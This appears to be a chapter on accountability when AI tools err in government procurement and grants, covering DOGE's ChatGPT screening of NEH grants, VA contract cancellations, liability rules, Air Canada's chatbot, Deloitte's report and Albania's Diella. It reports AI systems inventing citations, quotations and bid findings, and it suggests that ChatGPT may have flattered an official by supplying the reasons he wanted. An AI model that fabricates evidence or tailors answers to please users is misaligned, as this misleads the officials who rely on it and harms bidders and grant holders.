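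Other evidence raises doubts about the review. Many people inside the department told ProPublica that they could not see who made the final decisions. Before Lavingia arrived, staff sometimes had only hours to defend a contract that DOGE had picked out, and could use no more than 255 characters, or roughly 40 words. If this practice continued, a nurse or researcher would have had to defend any contract that was wrongly flagged.

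Lavingia defended the tool by saying that nobody could review 90,000 contracts by hand in 30 days. That is true of a careful review, but officials needed to read closely only the contracts that the tool flagged, because any it overlooked would continue. Reading 2,000 contracts at an hour each would occupy about 13 people for a month, in a department with nearly 500,000 employees. If officials had done this, the tool's mistakes would have wasted some reading time, but the department would not have lost a gene sequencer.

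Contractors had little chance to object to the tool. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, notes that the department had not disclosed AI's role in choosing which contracts to cancel. But Lavingia posted a version of the code on a personal web page in late March, and some contractors wrote to ask about it. After ProPublica's report, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Angus King asked the department's inspector general to investigate the cancellations, including the use of AI.

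### ChatGPT and the humanities grants

The National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) funds research, books, archives and museums. Termination letters for the more than 1,400 grants at the center of the dispute over missing records went out in April 2025. The grants were worth over $100 million. *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (McMahon, 2026) gives the best account of how this happened, drawing on emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony that were available by then.

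NEH staff had first rated the grants for their connection to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects the president opposed in his orders. Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh of DOGE then looked for more to cut. Fox searched the descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay". He also pasted more than 1,100 short descriptions into ChatGPT with the question "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to begin with yes or no and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters.

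Fox testified that he had not defined DEI and did not know how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications. ChatGPT answered yes for the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, old radio recordings of the Boston Pops orchestra, and talks about Chinese American veterans, but no for a reading program for veterans in West Texas.

McMahon suggests that ChatGPT may have supplied reasons to cancel because it detected that Fox wanted them. Nobody tested this, and the "no" answers are some evidence against it. The words "at all" may be a sufficient explanation, since almost any work of history relates to some group of people.

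Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but the government could not name one grant that he had spared after disagreeing with ChatGPT. Under questioning, he defended its answers, agreeing that a documentary about an 1873 massacre of Black Americans was DEI because it focused on "a singular race". Grants could be canceled even when ChatGPT answered no. DOGE marked 1,057 of the canceled grants as DEI and ended hundreds more without that label, because the previous administration had awarded them.

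Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, testified that he had not known ChatGPT was used and that he thought AI was the wrong tool for the job. He had asked DOGE to spare grants whose stated rationale showed no link to DEI, but added in the same email that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected the request. Fox then sent the termination letters from an address outside the agency, with McDonald's typed signature.

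### Why the grant holders won

The American Council of Learned Societies and two other scholarly associations sued on May 1, 2025, and the Authors Guild and several grant holders did so later that month. They claimed that the terminations were arbitrary, punished viewpoints and exceeded DOGE's powers. They later added a claim of discrimination by race, sex and other protected traits.

On May 7, 2026, McMahon ruled for them on three grounds. Congress had given authority over the grants to NEH's chairperson, not to DOGE. Ending grants because they seemed to favor DEI, or because the Biden administration had awarded them, violated the First Amendment. Choosing which grants to end based on race, religion, sex and similar traits violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection.

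The government argued that a new administration may change its priorities and need not fund every kind of speech. McMahon accepted that a new administration may set lawful priorities for future grants. But in the precedents the government cited, Congress itself had limited the funding, whereas Congress had told NEH to support work on minority and tribal cultures.

All three grounds for the ruling would still have applied if Fox had given the same question to an intern instead of ChatGPT. ChatGPT mattered mainly as evidence, because its answers left a written reason beside each grant. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any bias in the classifications. McMahon replied that ChatGPT was "the Government's chosen instrument" and that DOGE had adopted its answers as the government's own.

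The judge did not decide whether the terminations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the claim that would have most directly tested whether an agency may rely on a chatbot's one-line reading of a summary. The ruling is strong authority that an agency cannot blame its software for discrimination, but it does not settle how careful an agency must be when it uses AI without discriminating.

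McMahon declared the terminations void and ordered the government to withdraw the letters. She also barred it from ending the same grants again on similar grounds or using the letters to justify spending the money elsewhere. She did not order it to pay anyone immediately. By June 30, NEH was offering to reinstate grants, according to Times Higher Education's *NEH offers to reinstate grants after losing court battle* (2026).

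### The two cases compared

| Question | Veterans Affairs contracts | Humanities grants |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | Department officials, by its own account; many staff could not tell which ones | Fox and Cavanaugh, the court found, although McDonald testified that he was the "final decider" |
| On what record? | The model saw the opening pages; what officials read afterward is not public | Short descriptions in a spreadsheet |
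| For what stated reason? | The work was wasteful, duplicated other work or could be done by employees | The letters cited the president's agenda; the spreadsheets cited DEI |
| With what remedy? | Normally payment for work done and the costs of stopping | The court voided the terminations but ordered no payment |

The humanities case looks worse than the VA case partly because a court made the government disclose more evidence. The government's first record was incomplete and contained nothing about AI, and the fuller search that Judge McMahon ordered produced about 3,700 more documents. If VA officials read each flagged contract before ending it, their files should show who read it and what they concluded. The department could use those files to answer the main criticism of the tool, which it cannot do with general assurances.

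The NEH letters also show why a reviewer should compare the stated reason with the working papers. One version told recipients that their grants did not comply with the grant terms, but DOGE had never examined whether any recipient had broken those terms. Even without the rule against supplying reasons later, that explanation would have failed because no facts supported it.

### The law on ending a grant

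Federal rules let an agency end a grant if the recipient breaks its terms. They also let it do so, "to the extent authorized by law", if the award no longer serves the program's goals or the agency's priorities. McMahon held that this clause gave DOGE no power to cancel grants. A federal judge in Massachusetts has ruled more broadly that agencies may not use the clause to end existing awards merely because priorities have changed. Law360's *Feds Want Grant Ruling Foiling Priorities Stayed For Appeal* reports that the government asked her to suspend that ruling while it appealed, and *Mass. Judge Nixes Feds' Bid To Stay Grant Termination Ruling* reports that she refused.

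A grant holder must also find the right court. In two emergency orders in 2025, the Supreme Court indicated that many disputes over canceled grants belong in the Court of Federal Claims. That court can award money but, outside bid protests, has little power to make an agency reverse a decision. McMahon kept jurisdiction over the humanities case because it rested on the Constitution and on DOGE's lack of authority. The Authors Guild's side conceded that the Supreme Court's orders appeared to bar its claim that the government had acted arbitrarily. A scholar whose only complaint is that ChatGPT misread a summary may therefore have no court that can restore the grant.

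### Why a contractor has less protection than a losing bidder

Nearly every federal contract lets the government end it "for convenience", even if the contractor is not at fault. The standard clause requires only that the contracting officer decide that doing so is in the government's interest. Since *G. L. Christian & Associates v. United States* (1963), courts have read the clause into contracts that omitted it. The clause is reasonable because needs change and taxpayers should not have to buy things the government no longer wants. Contractors accept the risk when they sign.

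Suppose the agency ends Company B's five-year, $11.5 million help-desk contract after two years because a model classified the work as something employees could do. With equal yearly payments, $6.9 million of work remains. The agency must pay for the work done, including a reasonable profit on it, and for reasonable costs of stopping, such as ending an equipment lease. It does not owe the profit on the remaining work, which would be $690,000 at a 10% margin.

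Company B may lose even if it proves that the model was wrong. Company A could challenge the original award by showing that the agency had departed from the solicitation and that the error mattered, but no solicitation governs the decision to terminate a contract. Under *Krygoski Construction v. United States* (1996), a termination for convenience breaches the contract only if officials acted in bad faith or abused their discretion. Courts presume that officials acted in good faith, and showing that a decision was foolish is not enough to overcome that presumption.

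Company B also has weaker procedural protections. The agency doesn't owe it a debriefing, GAO normally refuses to review terminations, and the termination isn't automatically paused while the company objects. The company can take a claim to the contracting officer and then to a board or the Court of Federal Claims. If it wins, it will normally get money rather than the contract, though it may get more money than Company A could have recovered.

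Company B's best argument would be that no official made the determination the clause requires. *Schlesinger v. United States* (1968) offers some support. Under pressure from a Senate subcommittee, the Navy had terminated a contract for default, and the court held that the Navy had not used its own judgment. But the court treated the termination as one for convenience, so the supplier received only what the Navy would have owed if it had terminated for convenience from the start.

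A contractor has more protection if the government cancels its contract to punish it for speech. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court held that a county could not end a trash hauler's contract in retaliation for his criticism of its officials. The humanities grant holders could rely on the First Amendment because their grants paid for books, films and research. This protection will seldom help a company that services ceiling lifts, because it is unlikely to have expressed a view that the government would punish.

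## Assigning responsibility for an agent's errors

The judge in the humanities-grants case would not let the government blame ChatGPT, but that does not settle who is responsible when an agent's error causes a company to lose a contract. Suppose the agent reports that Company A plans to hire most of its help-desk technicians after the contract starts. The bid contains no such plan, but the evaluation board adopts the finding and the source selection authority relies on it in choosing Company B. The board, the authority, the agency that bought the bid-reading tool, the company that built it, and the company that developed the underlying language model all had some part in the error.

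Answering for an error can mean explaining it, correcting it, paying for it or being disciplined for it. Company A wants an explanation, a new evaluation and probably reimbursement of its costs, while a member of Congress may care more about whether anyone lost a job. American law divides these responsibilities among different parties, and the table shows roughly who bears each one in a federal purchase.

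| | Explains | Corrects | Pays | Faces discipline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official who signs | Yes, in the written decision | Yes, within delegated authority | Almost never | Possibly |
| Evaluation board | Yes, in its report and at the debriefing | By evaluating again | Almost never | Possibly |
| Agency | Yes, in a protest | Yes, and it can stop using the tool | Yes, but mostly just bid and protest costs | Only criticism from Congress and auditors |
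| Tool supplier | To the agency, if the contract requires it | Repairs the tool, if the contract requires it | What the contract allows | Poor ratings, termination or exclusion from federal work |
| Model developer | Rarely, unless it is also the supplier | By choice, in a later version | Rarely | Only if it holds a federal contract |

### Explaining and correcting

The officials who owe Company A an explanation may be unable to give a full one, because the license may deny them access to the tool's internal logs. The supplier has that information but owes Company A no explanation, because the two have no contract. The officials can still read the bid and admit that it contains no hiring plan, which is the part of the explanation Company A needs most.

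The contracting officer is responsible for correcting the award. A written appointment, known as a warrant, limits each officer's authority, often to contracts below a certain value. Within those limits, the officer can reopen the competition, end Company B's contract or ask the board to repeat its evaluation. The codified Federal Acquisition Regulation also forbids officers to enter into a contract until they have ensured that it meets all legal requirements, so an officer cannot disclaim responsibility for the agent's mistake.

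However, the officer usually has no authority over the AI tool, because another office bought it. An officer may be able to fix the help-desk award but be unable to stop the tool from making the same mistake in the next purchase.

### Discipline

An agency can revoke a contracting officer's warrant and reprimand, suspend or dismiss any employee involved. Most career employees can appeal a serious penalty to the Merit Systems Protection Board. In *Douglas v. Veterans Administration* (1981), the board listed twelve factors for judging whether a penalty is reasonable, including whether the employee had clear notice of the rule and whether there were mitigating circumstances. An evaluator would have a good defense if managers had praised the tool and allowed one afternoon to check 120 findings, but not if the evaluator had a week and never opened the bids.

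Officials who paste a bid into a public chatbot risk personal penalties. The Procurement Integrity Act prohibits them from knowingly disclosing a company's bid information before the award, with civil penalties of up to $50,000 per violation. No court appears to have decided whether giving a bid to a chatbot counts as disclosure.

The usual penalty for a supplier is a poor performance rating, which other agencies consult before they buy. In serious cases, the government can bar a company from federal contracts. A single invented finding would not justify a ban, but one might be justified if the company hid how often it knew its agent invented findings.

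### Who pays

Under sovereign immunity, people can sue the federal government for money only where Congress has consented. For bid protests, that consent covers little more than the costs of bidding and protesting, and it excludes lost profit. If GAO recommends that an agency pay a company's protest costs, the agency normally pays them from the funds for the purchase.

The Federal Tort Claims Act allows some lawsuits over federal employees' negligence, but it excludes claims based on misrepresentation or on officials' use of discretion. A company that sued because the agency had carelessly misdescribed its bid would therefore probably lose. It couldn't sue the evaluator instead, because federal employees have been immune since 1988 from ordinary negligence suits over their official work. In *United States v. Smith* (1991), the Supreme Court held that this immunity applies even when the government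 is immune too, so an injured person may have nobody to sue. Officials can sometimes be liable for violating the Constitution, but qualified immunity often protects them, as it did the two agency leaders in the Michigan case.

Personal immunity has a reasonable purpose, because officials who could lose their savings over a wrong decision would avoid making decisions. Federal law makes an exception for certifying officers, who approve government payments. They must repay an improper payment they certified, unless they relied on official records and could not have found the mistake with reasonable diligence. Congress could adopt a similar rule for source selection, and the diligence test would protect an official who had checked the bids.

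Company A would also struggle to sue the supplier or developer. American courts generally do not let people recover purely financial losses from a company whose product was defective if they had no contract with it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive treats software as a product, and member states must apply it from December 9, 2026. But it compensates individuals for injury, damaged property and lost data, so it would not help a company that lost a contract.

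### Wrong answers from a government chatbot

An agent can also cause losses by giving a company or a benefit claimant the wrong answer. In *Federal Crop Insurance Corporation v. Merrill*, Idaho farmers told a federal agency's local committee that they were growing spring wheat, mostly on land where winter wheat had failed. The committee assured them they could insure all of it. After drought destroyed most of the crop, the agency refused to pay because a published regulation excluded wheat reseeded on such land.

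The Supreme Court ruled for the agency by five votes to four, holding that the regulation bound the farmers even though they had not known about it and had relied on the committee's advice. Justice Robert Jackson, in dissent, thought it absurd to expect farmers to know what was in the Federal Register. The Court ruled similarly in *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), where a retired Navy welder lost six months of disability payments after following outdated official advice about how much he could earn. It held that courts could not order a payment that Congress had not authorized.

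A private company has no such protection. In 2022 Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about discounted fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot said Moffatt could apply for the discount after buying a ticket, which contradicted the airline's policy elsewhere on the site. Air Canada refused the refund and, in effect, argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia rejected that argument, found the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation, and awarded C$650.88 in damages. The decision does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is hard to fault, since the airline chose the chatbot and controlled the website.

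*Merrill* prevents one careless employee from committing public money against the wishes of Congress. The case for this rule is weaker when an agency puts a chatbot on its website, encourages the public to rely on it and gives thousands of people the same wrong answer. But *Merrill* remains the law, so if an agency's agent tells Company B that a staffing schedule is optional when the solicitation requires one, the company omits the schedule at its own risk. An agency that lets an agent answer bidders' questions should therefore have the contracting officer check each answer and send any change in the requirements to every bidder as a formal amendment.

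### What agencies can demand from suppliers

Contracts determine most of what a supplier owes for an agent's errors. OMB memorandum M-25-22 covers AI purchases that agencies have begun since the start of October 2025. It requires agencies to secure terms that let them monitor a system's performance, to stop vendors from using nonpublic government data to train commercial models without consent, and to make it practical to switch suppliers. It does not specify who pays when an agent fabricates a finding.

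Agencies also have little leverage to get better terms. GSA has signed below-market agreements with leading AI companies on their standard commercial terms, according to Tillipman. Such terms commonly cap a vendor's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous year. In August 2025 OpenAI agreed to offer ChatGPT Enterprise to federal agencies for $1 per agency for a year. Under such a cap, an agency could have recovered at most $1.

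The standard federal clause for commercial products has a similar effect. Unless the supplier has given an express warranty, it does not have to pay for losses that follow from defects in a product the government has accepted, such as the cost of repeating an evaluation.

An indemnity, which is a promise to cover someone else's losses, seldom covers losses from an AI agent's errors in procurement. AI vendors usually offer one for copyright claims, which doesn't help when a losing bidder complains. Some commercial terms instead require the customer to indemnify the vendor. Federal agencies generally cannot make an open-ended promise of that kind, because they may not commit money that Congress has not provided.

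GSA has been drafting a stronger clause. Its March 2026 draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), drew on M-25-22 to define "American AI Systems". According to Crowell's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), the draft made the contractor responsible for the compliance of any company that provided or licensed the AI the contractor used. A June draft divided the duties among four kinds of company, from the model's developer to the firm that delivers the finished product.

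The final version took effect on October 19, 2026, and drops the four roles. The prime contractor, which holds the contract with the government, remains responsible for carrying out the clause. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, describes its main terms:

- The contractor must make "reasonable efforts" to design and configure the model to prioritize accuracy and acknowledge uncertainty.
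- It must tell the agency within seven days of any change that materially worsens the model's performance or truthfulness.
- The government may run its own automated tests and may suspend use of the model at any time.
- If the government terminates the contract for cause, the contractor's liability for the cost of shutting the system down cannot exceed 25% of the order.

GSA's AI contract clause overrides conflicting commercial terms and covers agentic systems, according to the law firm Wiley Rein's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. An agency can therefore stop using a bad tool quickly. Recovering money will be harder, because a supplier can make reasonable efforts and still sell an agent that invents findings. Shutdown costs also don't include the cost of losing a bid protest.

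The clause may not cover every log either, because its definition of the model's outputs excludes "technical system-level generated information", which might include the record of which files the agent opened. An agency that wants that record should name it in the contract, along with the prompts and drafts. It could also ask for a warranty that every quotation in a finding appears in the bid, which both sides can check with a text search.

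### Deloitte's refund

In 2025, Deloitte agreed to refund the final installment of its fee for a report to the Australian government that contained errors. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations had paid about A$440,000 for the report, which reviewed the computer system behind automatic penalties for welfare recipients. Chris Rudge, a legal academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited research that did not exist. It also contained an invented quotation from the court's decision in Deanna Amato's Robodebt case. In October the department published a corrected version, which disclosed that Deloitte had used an OpenAI model. The department maintained that the report's recommendations still stood.

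Deloitte corrected the report and paid a refund, but it explained its use of AI only after an outsider had found the errors. Neither Deloitte nor the department appears to have announced any disciplinary action. The refund was fairly easy to arrange because Deloitte had promised a finished report and anyone could check its citations. But when an agency runs a bid-reading tool itself, the supplier has delivered only the software and can argue that the agency's staff produced the evaluation.

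GSA's new clause would not normally have covered a case like Deloitte's. According to Will, it does not apply when a contractor uses AI internally and the government neither receives nor accesses the tool, unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. The clause might therefore not cover a contractor that uses its own agent to help an evaluation board, so the agency should ask about such use before it hires the contractor.

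### Why responsibility disperses

In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands", in which so many officials contribute to a government decision, in so many ways, that it is difficult even in principle to say who is morally responsible for it. Thompson was wary of simply blaming the person at the top, because leaders can accept responsibility as a ritual and face no consequences. He was equally wary of blaming the whole group, because that lets each member escape blame. He preferred to judge officials by what they personally contributed and whether ignorance or compulsion excused them.

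In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that people can fairly be held responsible only for what they can foresee and control. He argued that a machine that learns may act on rules that nobody wrote or can predict, in which case neither its maker nor its operator has the control that would justify blaming them.

Matthias's argument is weak for bid evaluation. Everyone involved can predict that an agent will invent some findings, even though nobody can predict which ones. A board that expects two or three false findings among 120 can arrange to look for them, and if it does not, its members have failed to do something they fully controlled. The argument would be stronger if an agent erred in a way that no test or earlier purchase had given anyone reason to expect.

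In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish warned that people who operate automated systems can take the blame for failures even when they had little control over what happened. She compared them to the part of a car that crumples in a crash, because they absorb the blame and so protect the technology and its makers. One of her examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, who had little practice flying by hand at that altitude, lost control. Public attention focused more on their mistakes than on the system that had left them out of practice.

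A log of who accepted each finding helps with Thompson's problem, because it shows what each person contributed. But it can make Elish's problem worse, because it records that Evaluator 2 accepted the false finding at 4:50 p.m. and not that a manager had cut the review from a week to a day. Agencies should therefore also record who approved the tool, what the tests found and who set the deadline.

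### The agency, the official or the supplier

Holding the agency responsible is simplest for a bidder harmed by an agent's error, because the bidder doesn't have to work out who inside the government made the mistake. The agency chose the tool, set the workload and kept the savings, and it can change its practice in every later purchase. But it pays with public money, and the bill may go to the office that needed the purchase, while the managers who chose the tool are unaffected. An agency could reduce this problem by charging the costs of a bid protest to the office that approved the tool.

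One argument for holding the signing official responsible is that nobody else had the authority to refuse the award. An official who expects to explain the decision in person will also probably read the bid more carefully, whereas if everyone shares the blame, no one has a strong reason to open it. The main objection, drawn from Elish's work, is that the official may control neither the tool nor the deadline. Harsh penalties might also lead officials to hide their use of AI. It would be fairer to discipline officials for signing without checking than for missing an error after a careful check, because officials with enough time can control whether they check.

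The argument for holding the supplier responsible is economic. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that whoever can avoid accidents most cheaply should bear their cost. A supplier can protect all its customers at once by blocking any finding whose quotation does not appear in the bid. But it cannot judge whether a genuine quotation shows a weakness in the bid or stop a hurried official from signing, and agencies might check less if they knew the supplier would pay.

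Under Calabresi's test, the supplier is therefore responsible for invented quotations and the agency for most other errors. If the agent misses a bid's page on night cover, for example, the agency's evaluator can catch the error most easily by searching the bid. The model's developer is less involved in the purchase and may not know that anyone is using its model to judge bids.

### Albania's AI "minister"

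In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, introduced an AI system called Diella as a minister who would make public tenders "100% incorruptible", according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025). Until then, Diella had been a chatbot on the government's public services website. Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción* that the state agency that runs the website built the chatbot with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI.

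Diella has never legally been a minister. The Albanian government's official cabinet list makes Rama responsible for Diella's "establishment and functioning". Thirty-nine opposition members of parliament asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that provided for the virtual minister. They argued that the decrees created a ministry and powers with no basis in the constitution.

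The court rejected their request on October 8, 2026. It held that using a technological tool cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers, according to Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026). The court's full reasoning, published on November 9, describes Diella as a program with no legal capacity that is neither an official nor a ministry, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026), which quotes the decision.

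The court rejected the opposition's challenge on the same reasoning. Since Diella holds no office, there was no minister whose eligibility the court could examine. It also held that the decrees affected only Rama and set no general rule that it could review. Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes that the decrees remain in force. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down.

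The ruling leaves Rama answerable for Diella, but mainly to parliament and voters. A company that lost a tender because of Diella's error would still need the body running the tender to explain and correct the decision. The only person known to have sued over Diella is Anila Bisha, an actor who says she agreed to let the government use her face and voice for a website assistant, but not for a minister. She is suing Rama, the cabinet, the state agency and a private company for €1 million, according to *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (Shehu, 2026).

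Shehu found in February 2026 that Diella was still a chatbot in practice, with no public evidence that it decided anything. The government has since described bigger plans in the Media and Information Agency's *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*. Diella would collect each bidder's records from more than 40 public registers, which could spare companies a lot of paperwork. Rama also wants Diella to supervise the drafting of specifications and the evaluation of bids, while people keep making the decisions. That would reverse the usual safeguard, in which people supervise the software. It would then matter a great deal whether an evaluator could overrule Diella.

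In December 2025 a court placed senior officials of the state agency behind Diella under house arrest in an investigation into alleged corruption in public tenders. The agency was still under investigation for alleged bid-rigging in September 2026, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). The allegations concern people's conduct, not Diella's output, but whoever runs such a system can also influence which companies it favors.

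### One fabricated finding, from tool to award

Suppose the agent falsely writes of Company A's hiring plan that the company "will hire most technicians after the contract starts (page 18)". Page 18 lists 22 technicians who already work for the company. The official cites the hiring plan as one reason to pay Company B an extra $1.5 million.

| Stage | What went wrong | Who should have caught it | Who must answer, and how |
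|---|---|---|---|
| Model | It produced a hiring plan that is not in the bid | Nobody could have predicted this finding, but the developer could have measured how often such errors occur | The developer, to its own customers, if their contracts require it |
| Tool | It gave a page number but no quotation | The supplier, by blocking findings without a matching passage | The supplier repairs the tool and pays only if it gave a warranty |
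| Approval | The agency never tested the tool on finished purchases | The manager who approved it | The agency explains and changes its practice; the manager may face discipline |
| Evaluation | Evaluator 2 accepted the finding without opening page 18 | Evaluator 2, and then the board's chair | Both explain; discipline depends on how much time they had |
| Award | The official repeated the finding as a reason for the choice | The official, by reading the page behind each reason | The official explains; the contracting officer reopens the award |
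| Debriefing | The agency repeated the finding to Company A | The contracting officer, by opening the bid beforehand | The agency corrects the award and pays any costs GAO recommends |

Evaluator 2 could have stopped the error most easily, since reading page 18 would have taken a minute or two. That does not excuse the manager, whose untested tool could send similar findings to every board in the agency. The official's duty is narrower than the board's but stricter. The official did not need to recheck all 120 findings, but should have read the source page for any finding that helped justify spending another $1.5 million.

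The amount Company A could recover would depend on its size. Suppose it spent $40,000 on its bid and $120,000 on lawyers, who worked 200 hours at $600 an hour. If GAO sustained the protest and recommended paying both costs, a small business could claim up to $160,000. For a larger company, the law limits lawyers' fees to $150 an hour unless the agency agrees to more, for example because of inflation. At that rate, it would recover $30,000 for its lawyers and $70,000 in all. If the company had expected a 10% profit on its $10 million bid, it could earn that $1 million only by winning the new evaluation.

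The agency would pay those costs and the cost of evaluating the bids again, and the official and Evaluator 2 would pay nothing. If the agency had bought the tool through a $200,000 order under GSA's clause and terminated that order for cause, it could recover at most $50,000 from the supplier, and only for the cost of shutting the tool down.
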